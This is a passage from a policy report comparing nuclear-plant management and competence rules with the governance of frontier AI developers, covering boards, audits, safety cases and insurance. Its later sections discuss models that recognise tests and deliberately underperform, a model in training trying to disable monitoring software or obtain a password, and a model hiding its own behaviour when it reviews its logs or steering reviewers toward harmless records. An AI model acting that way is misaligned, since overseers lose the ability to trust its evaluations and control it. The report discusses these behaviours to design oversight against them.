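The NRC included Part 55 in a separate package announced in September. The agency's summary lists ten changes, including one to "add flexibility for licensing reactor control-room staff", as Hale reported. None of the ten concerns the qualifications of plant managers or executives. The package is probably the rule on licensing, decommissioning and oversight that the Health Physics Society's *NRC Proposed Rules* (2026) listed for June. PolicyRisk's *NRC Refreshes Forms for Nuke Plant License Bureaucracy* gives 9 November as the deadline for comments on that rule, only two weeks before the order's deadline.

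The guide on managers' qualifications has not changed so far. The July draft of the training manual still cites the 2019 edition.

The NRC has also changed how outsiders can challenge a company's fitness. A final rule of 3 November 2026 sets strict deadlines for contested licensing hearings, usually with an 18-month schedule for the most complex cases. It also shortens the list of documents that participants must disclose, according to the National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026). The deadlines would normally apply to a challenge to a new company's first licence. They don't cover enforcement cases, so they might not apply to a dispute like the one over Three Mile Island's managers. Even the long hearings on Unit 1 did not reveal the falsified leak rates in time, so shorter hearings are unlikely to be better at testing whether managers are honest.

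### Less for operators to do, more for managers

Nieh argues that the reforms keep "strong safety margins" while removing unnecessary constraints. Some developers want the NRC to move even faster. The small-reactor developers Valar Atomics and Deep Fission, along with the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, supported an October 2026 rule that lets applicants reuse data from government reactor projects. Supporters called traditional licensing slow and expensive, according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*.

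The argument for relaxing operator staffing and examination requirements is strongest at the smallest plants. Paying 21 people to stand by for an accident that requires no action from them could make the reactor too expensive to build without making it noticeably safer. Examining them individually would also take up NRC examiners whom other plants need more.

Critics doubt that the NRC can still check what companies tell it. The Union of Concerned Scientists, Oregon's energy department and New York's energy research authority were sceptical of the October rule, and opponents warned it could bypass independent civilian oversight. The NRC replied it would still review every application independently. But commissioner Bradley Crowell told a congressional hearing in May that "the people that we've lost are the very senior, most experienced folks". The White House has proposed cutting nearly 200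 more full-time staff.

Crowell's warning about the agency's work in general applies especially to self-reliant plants. An NRC examiner can tell whether a candidate followed a procedure, but judging whether a new reactor needs no human help takes a reviewer with long experience. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a group of outside experts, could supply some of that experience. In November 2026 the NRC moved to limit the committee's reviews to what the law requires and to "novel or noteworthy" safety issues, according to The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026). At least the first few plants that claim to need no operator action ought to count as novel.

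New companies are also likely to find management harder than operation. A design that removes heat through an air duct still needs someone to keep the duct clear, stop contractors from narrowing it, and notice if the reactor runs hotter than the designer predicted. Managers decide how much to spend on those jobs, and a company building its first plant has no operating record to show that they decide well. The NRC could reasonably accept fewer licensed operators from such a company and, in return, require managers who can explain what the safety analysis depends on. Part 53 accepts fewer operators but does not require this of managers.

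## What AI developers' managers and directors are asked to know, 2023 to 2026

Companies building the most advanced AI systems are in much the same position as companies building new reactors. Governments want them to explain how they control their risks, but no law in the United States or the European Union requires a developer's chief executive or directors to show that they understand the explanation. By December 2026 some developers had directors who probably understood it, but the companies could legally replace them with people who didn't.

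### What the laws require

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised, among other things, to assign roles and responsibilities for managing severe risks from their models. Most later rules have likewise focused on assigning roles and responsibilities.

The EU's AI Act, which became law the same year, contains a competence requirement, but it applies to the AI companies' customers. Once that part of the Act applies, an organisation that uses a high-risk system, such as one that screens job applicants, must choose overseers with "the necessary competence, training and authority". As enacted, the Act also required companies to give their staff enough "AI literacy". Developers of the most powerful models have separate duties on testing, security and reporting serious incidents, but these include no qualification requirement for the people in charge.

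The European Commission published its voluntary *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* in July 2025 to help developers show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign it assign a board committee or an independent body to oversee severe risks, and "suitable" executives to manage them. The code does not define "suitable", which is also the word Britain's nuclear regulator now uses for a licensee's board. Another executive monitors the risks and must not also run the parts of the business that create them. This rule makes the executive more independent but does not ensure that they know more about the risks.

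The code is more specific about the qualifications of people who test models than about those of the directors who read the test reports. For testers, it suggests qualifications such as a doctorate or equivalent research experience in the relevant risk, or three years of applied work in the field.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework that includes a description of their "internal governance practices". A company could probably satisfy that with an organisation chart and a list of committees. The law also requires large developers to let employees report safety concerns anonymously, and to share the reports and the company's responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter. This makes it hard for directors to claim they never heard a warning, though they may still not know whether it was serious.

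New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. That version required a developer's safety protocol to designate "senior personnel to be responsible for ensuring compliance", but did not specify what those people should know. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing on amendments that brought it closer to California's law, and it takes effect in January 2027.

The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) counts three states with laws that require safety frameworks. The third is presumably Illinois, with SB 315. ARI's main complaint about these laws, in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, is that they do not guarantee adequate frameworks. A company can comply by faithfully following a weak framework.

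SB 813, a California bill introduced in 2025, was meant to have the state approve private bodies that would certify AI developers or their models. The state would judge the certifiers' competence, and any check on a developer's directors would depend on what the certifiers decided to examine.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump published the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence", a one-page agreement signed by the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) point out in *AISN #83* that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the meeting but did not sign, according to the Hindustan Times article *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

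The industry leaders who signed the White House's AI accord promised controls on their models, an internal team to check that the controls work, and an outside auditor to check them independently. They also promised to "designate an independent committee of the board of directors" to receive the resulting reports and make sure the company fixes any problems. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces these commitments, which do not require anyone on the committee to know about AI, security or the management of hazardous technology.

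The accord has no legal force. The National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* notes that it creates no penalties and assigns no federal agency to supervise it. The accord also leaves open who the auditors will be and what they must test.

The companies have since agreed to some dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that, after meeting the signatories on 3 December, the White House said they would hire an external auditor and form the internal team by 31 December 2026. They will "aim" to have the board committee meet by 31 January 2027 to review compliance. The auditors will be at work before some of these committees have met, and a company without a committee has about two months to find members.

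The table shows the position in December 2026.

| Instrument | Status | Duties of managers and directors | Test of their expertise |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Law, partly still to apply | Users of high-risk systems must appoint competent overseers | None for developers' managers or directors |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary | A board committee or independent body oversees severe risks, and "suitable" executives manage them | None; "suitable" is undefined |
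| California SB 53 | In force | Publish governance practices; officers and directors receive employees' safety reports every quarter | None |
| California SB 813 | Bill introduced in 2025 | Developers could seek certification from private bodies | None set by the state; certifiers might add one |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect January 2027 | Publish a safety framework; the 2025 text also required named senior staff | None |
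| Illinois SB 315 | Presumably enacted | Publish a safety framework | None known |
| White House Accord | Voluntary | An independent board committee receives reports from internal teams and the auditor | None |

### Who sits on the boards

Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee with two members, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026), which drew on the company's filing to sell shares to the public. They are Vas Narasimhan, who trained as a doctor and runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, who worked in Trump's first White House and was earlier Microsoft's finance chief. Neither made his career in AI research. Narasimhan has long experience of judging whether the evidence for a product's safety is good enough, which may be more useful on such a committee than the ability to train a model. But both will depend on the company's staff, or on outside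 advisers, for the technical part of the judgement.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of people with no financial stake in Anthropic, can appoint four of the company's seven directors. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes the trustees as having expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. According to Anthropic, one of them, the former California judge Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, helped lead the state's working group on frontier models. These descriptions show whom the company wanted, but they are not requirements for future trustees.

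Kevin Frazier, a law lecturer who studies AI, called the choice of Anthropic's trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a reading of the filing, concluded that the trust still looks like a good governance body and "not an AI safety body". He also thinks the founders, who hold 50.1 per cent of the votes on general shareholder matters, could overrule the trust with their employees' support.

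OpenAI has more AI expertise at this level. Its nonprofit foundation controls the commercial company and has a Safety and Security Committee chaired by Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. When the committee became independent in September 2024, its other members were a technology entrepreneur, a former head of the US National Security Agency and a former general counsel of Sony. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who once led work at OpenAI on making models follow human intentions, joined the foundation's board in September 2026. He is also a non-voting observer on the commercial board.

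OpenAI's arrangements are meant partly to protect directors' independence. Kolter sits only on the nonprofit foundation's board, but many of his colleagues sit on both boards. *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, as saying it was "hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". It is also unclear whether a committee of the foundation's board would count as the board committee that the White House Accord describes.

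Nasdaq requires every director on a listed company's audit committee to be able to read and understand basic financial statements. The rule covers Anthropic, which went public in November 2026, as well as Meta, Nvidia and Google's parent, Alphabet. Nasdaq has no equivalent rule for a committee that oversees the safety of AI models.

### Who approves a release or a training run

At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses a model's risks and recommends safeguards. The chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone he designates then decides whether the model is safe enough to release. Altman doesn't need the directors' approval, but under an October 2025 agreement with California's attorney general, the board's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds.

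OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, allows a model to be "approved for continued development and internal use" if its remaining risks are acceptable, but does not identify who approves it. OpenAI (2026) presented the framework as an explanation of how its practices fit the new laws in California and Europe.

The framework also divides legal responsibility between two companies. OpenAI OpCo is responsible for complying with California's law, and OpenAI Ireland Limited with the European code. The Irish company's directors oversee severe risks "for EU purposes", though a different part of the group builds the models in another country. OpenAI does not explain what these directors need to know, or whether they could stop a release that head office wanted.

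Under the 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether to deploy a model. They had to share the decision, and the reports behind it, with the board and the trust before going ahead. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and former physics professor, became the officer in 2024. The policy described the officer's duties but set no qualifications, and Anthropic has since rewritten it. The company's share prospectus doesn't settle who must make deployment decisions. Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit requirement to leave them to the board.

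When a Google DeepMind model reaches a warning threshold, "appropriate corporate governance bodies" review the response plan, according to *All the Lab's AI Safety Plans* (2025). The examples given are a council on the safety of highly capable AI, a wider responsibility and safety council, and Google's trust and compliance council. All three are internal, so the company's technical experts are closer to the decision than Alphabet's directors are.

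ARI says the Trump administration is "regularly preventing" releases based on criteria it has not specified. If so, officials may be a stronger check on releases than most boards, but a company cannot easily prepare to meet criteria it doesn't know.

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which he committed the company to having outside evaluators work inside it. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). Mowshowitz notes that this is the only one of Amodei's proposals Anthropic will carry out alone, because it wants the whole industry to adopt the others. These evaluators could tell a board about a problem that managers had played down, if they can report to the board directly and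 its members recognise the problem as important.

### Safety cases for directors to read

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), a safety case for an AI system has to show that the system is "acceptably safe to deploy in a given context". In September 2026 OpenAI issued a statement on safety cases for training, which comes before deployment. A company making a safety case for training can't rely on tests of the final model, because it hasn't finished building it. ARI points to evidence that models can reach dangerous levels of capability while only the developer's own staff are using them, which is a good reason to try.

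No frontier developer appears to have published a safety case addressed to its board, or to have described how its directors learn to read one. OpenAI's nearest equivalent is a written justification for accepting a model's risks. OpenAI says this includes "reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the justification may no longer hold", which a British nuclear inspector would also want to see. But its framework does not commit the company to sending these justifications to directors. The foundation's safety committee and the Irish board do receive material changes to the framework. The only staff training mentioned in the framework is for employees and contractors, to protect against insider threats.

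Anthropic's 2025 policy went further by requiring that the board and the trust receive the reports behind each decision. That October the company published a pilot report, close in form to a safety case, arguing that the risk of its models sabotaging its work was very low. The evaluation organisation METR reviewed the report. Anthropic did not explain in either document how a director without technical training should assess the argument.

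Directors need some specific knowledge to read one of these documents properly. Suppose a committee learns that a new model failed to find any serious unknown flaws in well-defended software. OpenAI treats a single round of such testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, because better tools or more skilful prompting may bring out abilities that the testers missed. Its framework also describes models that can recognise a test when prompted and may deliberately underperform. A director should therefore ask how hard the testers tried and whether the model could have known it was being tested. A director could probably learn to ask those questions in a few days' training, but learning to judge the answers takes much longer.

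### What auditors would check

The main proposals for outside audits set stricter standards for the auditors than for the directors who would receive their reports. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls for auditors with deep expertise in AI evaluation, safety, security and governance. They would examine how a company makes safety decisions, read its governance records and interview its staff. Boards and executives would receive the full reports, and the public would receive a summary or redacted version.

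An auditor with that access could find out whether directors had understood a warning, for example by comparing a technical report with the minutes of the meeting that discussed it. But Brundage and colleagues' summary of their proposal doesn't list directors' competence among the things an audit should cover.

ARI proposes that each large developer name an officer responsible for maintaining and carrying out its safety framework. Federal examiners, modelled on the Federal Reserve's permanent supervision teams at the largest banks, would inspect the company's safety practices. ARI describes the officer's duties but specifies no required experience or training, so a company could appoint either a lawyer who can keep the documents in order or an engineer who can judge the quality of the tests.

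The industry may write its own standards first. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic hope to launch a safety standards body, without government oversight, by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026). The body could set qualifications for safety officers and directors, but its founders would then have to apply them to their own boards.

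## Which nuclear requirements would work for AI developers

Most researchers who have compared AI with nuclear technology focused on weapons rather than power stations. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. They cover the early atomic age, strategy between rival powers, international treaties and agencies, and domestic safety regulation. Only the works on domestic safety regulation deal directly with how a company doing hazardous work should be run, and Hatz describes this group as relatively new.

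### Weapons and power stations

The best-known objections to the comparison concern weapons. Chatham House's *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (2023) criticises proposals for an international AI agency modelled on the IAEA. The inspectors it describes check that countries do not divert civil nuclear material to military use. Plant managers' qualifications are handled separately, through the IAEA's safety standards and national regulators.

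AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) argues that AI differs from nuclear weapons in three ways. AI has far more uses. It also needs no ingredient as easy to control as enriched uranium, since people can smuggle chips and copy algorithms. Finally, even an old bomb transforms a country's position, while the value of an AI system rises gradually with its performance.

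These are good arguments against expecting a few governments to keep AI to themselves, but they have little bearing on whether a company's directors should understand a safety report. The same article recommends the US Food and Drug Administration and the International Civil Aviation Organization as models, and both deal with the safety of civilian products. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) notes that the drug, biotechnology, defence and chemical industries also have domestic regulation and standards. The case for checking a developer's competence therefore doesn't depend on AI being like nuclear weapons.

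Some of the other differences that Hatz lists also matter less when the comparison is with power stations. Private companies lead AI development, but private companies also own most American reactors. Foreign inspectors might struggle to find a secret AI project, but a national regulator would already know the companies it dealt with. The two differences that remain important are that AI changes much faster than reactors do and that people disagree about how dangerous it is, whereas everyone in the American nuclear industry had seen what happened at Three Mile Island.

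Hatz found the works on domestic safety regulation "quite optimistic". Several recommend that developers show in advance that their risks stay below a set limit, which is close to the British safety case. Others suggest that private auditors check a company's governance and security, while public bodies test the models where safety matters most.

*Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025) reviews safety schemes that the aviation and nuclear industries run for themselves, and concludes that voluntary schemes can play an important part in reducing AI risks. The nuclear record only partly supports this, since INPO's private warnings at Peach Bottom achieved little until the NRC shut the plant.

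### What each requirement depends on

The nuclear requirements worked, where they did, under particular conditions. AI developers meet some of those conditions in 2026 but not others:

| Requirement | What it depends on at nuclear plants | Do AI developers have it? |
|---|---|---|
| State examination | Known accident sequences, simulators, and examiners who know the right response | Simulators would be easy to make; agreed accident sequences are scarce |
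| Experience standard for a post | A job that changes slowly, and enough people who have done it | Mostly no |
| Company's own proof of competence | Knowledge inside the company, and a regulator that can refuse permission | Knowledge yes; such a regulator no |
| Intelligent customer | Staff who have done the kind of work the company buys | Yes, unless AI systems take over that work |
| Peer accreditation | Shared liability, a shared reputation and a strong regulator | A shared reputation only |
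| Competent board with independent oversight | Directors who control the money and hear from people other than managers | Control of the money yes; the rest varies by company |

### Examinations and experience

NRC examiners can judge whether a candidate should pass because engineers know broadly how a reactor behaves when it loses cooling water and what the crew should do. AI developers have no comparable list of accidents. Trout wrote in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) that the industry had not yet had a rare, severe accident of the kind experts warn about. Without agreement on how such accidents unfold, a state examiner would have trouble writing the questions and even more trouble marking the answers.

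Supporters of examinations could reply that AI companies are unusually well placed to build simulators. A utility has to build a replica of its control room, but an AI developer can run an isolated copy of its own software and plant a fault in it. For example, staff might discover during a drill that a model in training has obtained a password it should not have. An outside examiner could see whether they know who can stop the run, how quickly they cancel the password, and whether they keep the records that investigators would need.

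Outsiders could watch such drills now. A licence covering a whole job would be premature, because its syllabus would soon be out of date.

Experience standards have a similar problem. INPO spent four years analysing the key jobs at nuclear plants, and those jobs had changed little by the time it finished. Trout, by contrast, traces the science of controlling untrustworthy AI systems, and the science of testing AI systems for dangerous abilities, to papers he dates to 2024. If he is right, nobody will have five years' experience in either field by the end of 2026. A rule that required it would exclude everybody or, more likely, leave each company to decide what counted as equivalent.

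Experience of hazardous work may carry over to AI even though the technology is different. Someone who has investigated airline accidents or run drug trials has probably seen organisations explain away bad results. That experience would be most useful in the officer responsible for a developer's safety framework. Current rules set no qualifications for that post, but the NRC set a precedent in the 1970s with its stricter requirements for radiation protection managers.

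A similar rule for AI might require the officer to have five years of responsible safety work in AI or another hazardous industry, and the company to publish its reasons for thinking the officer is qualified. This would make it harder to appoint someone with no relevant experience, but it would not guarantee that the officer would be willing to resist the chief executive.

### Proof from the company

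The British approach depends less on jobs staying the same, because the company analyses the work and repeats the analysis when the work changes. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) gives a more general reason to think this approach would suit AI, which is that developers know more than officials do about their own systems. The paper therefore favours making developers find and develop adequate safety practices, under close supervision. Detailed rules may be better if adequate safety measures already exist, officials can write them down, and people outside the companies can improve on them. American nuclear regulation largely began with detailed rules and later moved towards principles.

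A developer could start by listing everyone whose work might affect safety and recording why it considers each one competent. It could then write down how many such people it needs, as British licensees do in their nuclear baseline. The list would include whoever can change the monitoring software, approve a training run or restrict an evaluator's access. The company might find, before any inspection, that only one person is able to do one of these jobs.

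One objection is that the company would be judging itself. AI auditors could reduce this problem by questioning people on the company's register at work, as ONR's inspectors do. But ONR can also withhold permission to operate, whereas AI companies don't need a licence from any American or European agency to train a model.

The nearest American equivalent, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which is not a regulator. An article in the law and security publication Lawfare suggests making the centre's model-testing work part of the core of a new federal supervisor outside the institute. It also warns that unless the supervisor is truly independent, it would follow the views of whichever party held power. For now, a register would give auditors something definite to check, but the company could ignore what they found.

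### Could developers police one another?

The co-chairman of the Deepwater Horizon commission said in 2010 that any version of INPO for oil companies would supplement strong federal regulation, Claims Journal reported.

Trout, who works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, argues that AI developers, like nuclear utilities, would all suffer from a disaster at one of them, but that each has an incentive to save money on safety and rely on the others' good reputation. He thinks the Frontier Model Forum, through which the main developers coordinate on risk, has a long way to go before it resembles INPO. The Forum has no legal authority, compulsory membership or government oversight, according to another article in Lawfare, and Elon Musk's xAI does not belong to it.

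INPO had advantages that the forum lacks. A utility has to belong to INPO to buy insurance from NEIL, the industry's mutual insurer. American utilities mostly sold power in separate territories during INPO's early years, so they could share a good maintenance method without losing customers to a rival.

Safety also helped pay for itself at nuclear plants. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) reports that 1998 research at MIT linked INPO's work to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output. An INPO executive told Camacho that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million. An AI developer that delays a release for more testing may lose sales without a comparable saving.

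INPO is having trouble with companies that don't share this history. Camacho reports that only one of the nine companies in a federal pilot programme for new reactors had joined INPO's programme for suppliers. An adviser to one of the others said that it was too early to commit but that the company would use INPO's best practices. INPO had signed confidentiality agreements with seven more companies outside the programme, so its influence may grow as they get closer to running a plant.

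A shared reputation can also give companies a reason to hide problems. According to Trout, GPU and the manufacturer of the Three Mile Island reactor abruptly settled their lawsuit under pressure from other plant owners, who wanted to avoid further damage to the industry. Developers in an AI version of INPO might likewise want an embarrassing test result to stay private.

Insurance could replace some of the missing pressure. Trout proposes that governments require the largest developers to insure against catastrophes, preferably through a specialised mutual insurer that they own together and that would have a financial reason to inspect them. He would bar developers from using a "captive", an insurer owned by the company it insures, to meet the requirement. He expects a looser rule, requiring perhaps $100 million of cover from almost any insurer, would lead the biggest companies to insure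 themselves.

This insurance would be hard to price. In a Substack essay, aashishreddy notes that nuclear insurers could study fairly stable reactor designs, physical limits on what could go wrong, and records of past incidents. Investigators could also trace harm back to a reactor. But AI systems change quickly, and if a criminal used a model's advice to make a weapon, several steps might separate the company from the victims.

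Trout accepts that insurers left to themselves would refuse catastrophic risks, exclude most of them from the policy, or charge more than 10 per cent of the maximum payout. But he argues that insurers also refused to cover the first nuclear plants, then studied the risks in advance once the government had pushed them into the market. This is a reasonable argument that cover could exist, but insurers could still misjudge which developers were well managed. An investor-owned insurer covered Three Mile Island's owner against public claims before the accident.

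A body with legal powers might suit competing companies better. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, reports that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an American standards body for frontier AI in July 2026. He would model it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which brokerage firms pay for and the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises. That authority can punish its members, and it requires brokers and many of the managers who supervise them to pass examinations. INPO has never required plant managers to pass examinations. An AI body would still have to decide what to require of developers' managers, but a developer could not escape its rules by leaving.

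### What a board can do now

The requirement that a board understand the risks and have its own source of advice depends on fewer outside conditions than any other nuclear requirement. Directors can already refuse to pay for a training run, and every company that signed the White House Accord has a safety committee or has promised one.

Unwillingness to hear bad news was a common failing in the ten disasters that ONR's researchers studied. Training in AI would not help directors who have this failing, but a company can make bad news harder to avoid by giving an independent team the right to bring problems directly to the directors and have its objections recorded in the minutes.

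TEPCO's oversight office dealt only with reactor safety, so the broken security detectors fell outside its work. An AI developer could make a similar mistake by asking its oversight team to examine only public releases. The team would also need to look at models in training, models staff use internally, and the security of the computers that hold them. This would cost little next to a large training run, and a company could do it without waiting for a law.

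### Worked example: an evaluator's report and a new training run

The idea of an intelligent customer can apply even to an AI developer that employs many of the leading researchers in its field, because the developer also buys expertise. Its outside evaluators are contractors, and the directors who receive their reports are often not researchers. ONR wrote its definition for nuclear sites, so the application to AI below is this report's own reasoning, not a published proposal, and the company is invented.

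The company wants to train a model with ten times the computing power used for its current one. In its safety case, the company claims that a model in training could not switch off the monitoring software without staff noticing. An outside evaluator told the current model to try this 60 times, and it failed every time. The evaluator reports finding no evidence that the model can do it. Managers ask the board to accept the report and approve the new run.

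ONR says that an intelligent customer should clearly understand how the work it buys relates to the safety case. An AI developer would have to meet all six parts of ONR's definition of the term.

1. **Understand where and when work is needed.** The evaluator tested the current model, but the safety case is about the next one. Someone at the company has to notice the gap and arrange tests at several points during the run, before the new model has become much more capable.

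2. **Specify the work.** "Is the model safe?" is too vague to answer. The company should ask whether the model can disable this monitoring system when it has the tools and access it would have during training. It should also decide beforehand which result would stop the run.

3. **Set suitable standards.** The contract should state how many attempts the evaluators will make, how much help they will give the model, and how they will look for signs that it recognised the test or failed deliberately. It should also set out the experience the testers need.

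4. **Supervise and control the work.** This part fits AI evaluation less neatly. A company that buys an earthquake study can direct its consultants closely, but an evaluator is checking the customer. Staff should therefore make sure that the evaluators get the access they need and test the right system, while the board's safety committee appoints them and receives their report directly. Managers can correct factual mistakes but should not be able to change the conclusions.

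5. **Review, evaluate and accept the work.** Sixty failures sound reassuring. But if the model could succeed 2 per cent of the time, it would still fail 60 independent attempts in a row about 30 per cent of the time (0.98 multiplied by itself 60 times is roughly 0.30). In a thousand attempts, it would succeed about 20 times. The committee could accept the report as evidence about the current model and approve only the first tenth of the new run, with fresh tests before it releases the rest of the money.

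6. **Own the outputs.** If the monitoring later fails, the directors cannot answer that the evaluator passed it. They should record which assumptions they relied on and which new evidence would make them withdraw their approval.

The directors would not need to know how to train a model. They would need to understand:

- which claim in the safety case the report supports, and which model it covers
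- how much a run of failed attempts can prove
- whether the model could have known it was being tested
- what the evaluators asked to see and did not get
- whether any member of staff disagrees with the managers' recommendation
- who can stop the run, and how quickly.

To specify and review contractors' work, as ONR expects of licensees, the AI company would need to keep people in-house who can:

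- explain the whole safety case, including the parts that contractors wrote
- design an evaluation and repeat a sample of its tests
- understand and repair the monitoring software
- stop the run without relying on the model or on software that it controls
- check all this independently and report to the safety committee.

Some of these people could be contractors who work inside the company, as ONR allows at nuclear sites. The power to stop the run should stay with employees, because a supplier could withdraw its staff during a dispute.

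### When AI systems do much of the work

Suppose the evaluators used an AI system to write their tests, and the company used its current model to read 2,000 records of that model's own behaviour and mark the suspicious ones. The model would be helping to judge itself. If it had learned to hide some behaviour from evaluators, it might also fail to mark the records of that behaviour.

An AI developer might argue that an AI system could count towards its in-house capability, much as an embedded contractor does for ONR. An AI reviewer doesn't get tired and may notice patterns that people miss. But a contractor can explain a decision to the board a year later and can lose work over a bad one. The developer may also replace its model within months, and would have to check the new one's competence from scratch.

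A better comparison is with "responsible designers", the outside firms that keep detailed knowledge of a plant's equipment. ONR expects the licensee's design authority to act as an intelligent customer of these firms. Similarly, an AI system could do most of the detailed analysis, as long as people at the company could still specify the work, question the results and reject them.

Staff can check the model's work by reading a random sample of the records. If the model has wrongly cleared 60 of the 2,000 records, a sample of 100 has about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them. If the model has wrongly cleared only 20, the chance falls to about 64 per cent, so the company would need a larger sample to be equally confident. Staff should choose the sample themselves, because a model that was hiding something could steer them towards harmless records.

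Another developer's model could also read all the records, and would probably make some different mistakes. But developers train their models on much of the same text and in similar ways, so both models might miss the same thing.

Even a well-chosen sample is useful only if the reader can recognise a suspicious record. Reviewers could lose that skill if the model did nearly all the reading, much as engineers do when their company contracts out its seismic analysis. The company would have to keep giving them some of this work, even when the model could do it faster. It should also test them now and then by slipping in records with known problems. If they stopped finding the problems, the directors could no longer rely on their review of the evaluator's report.
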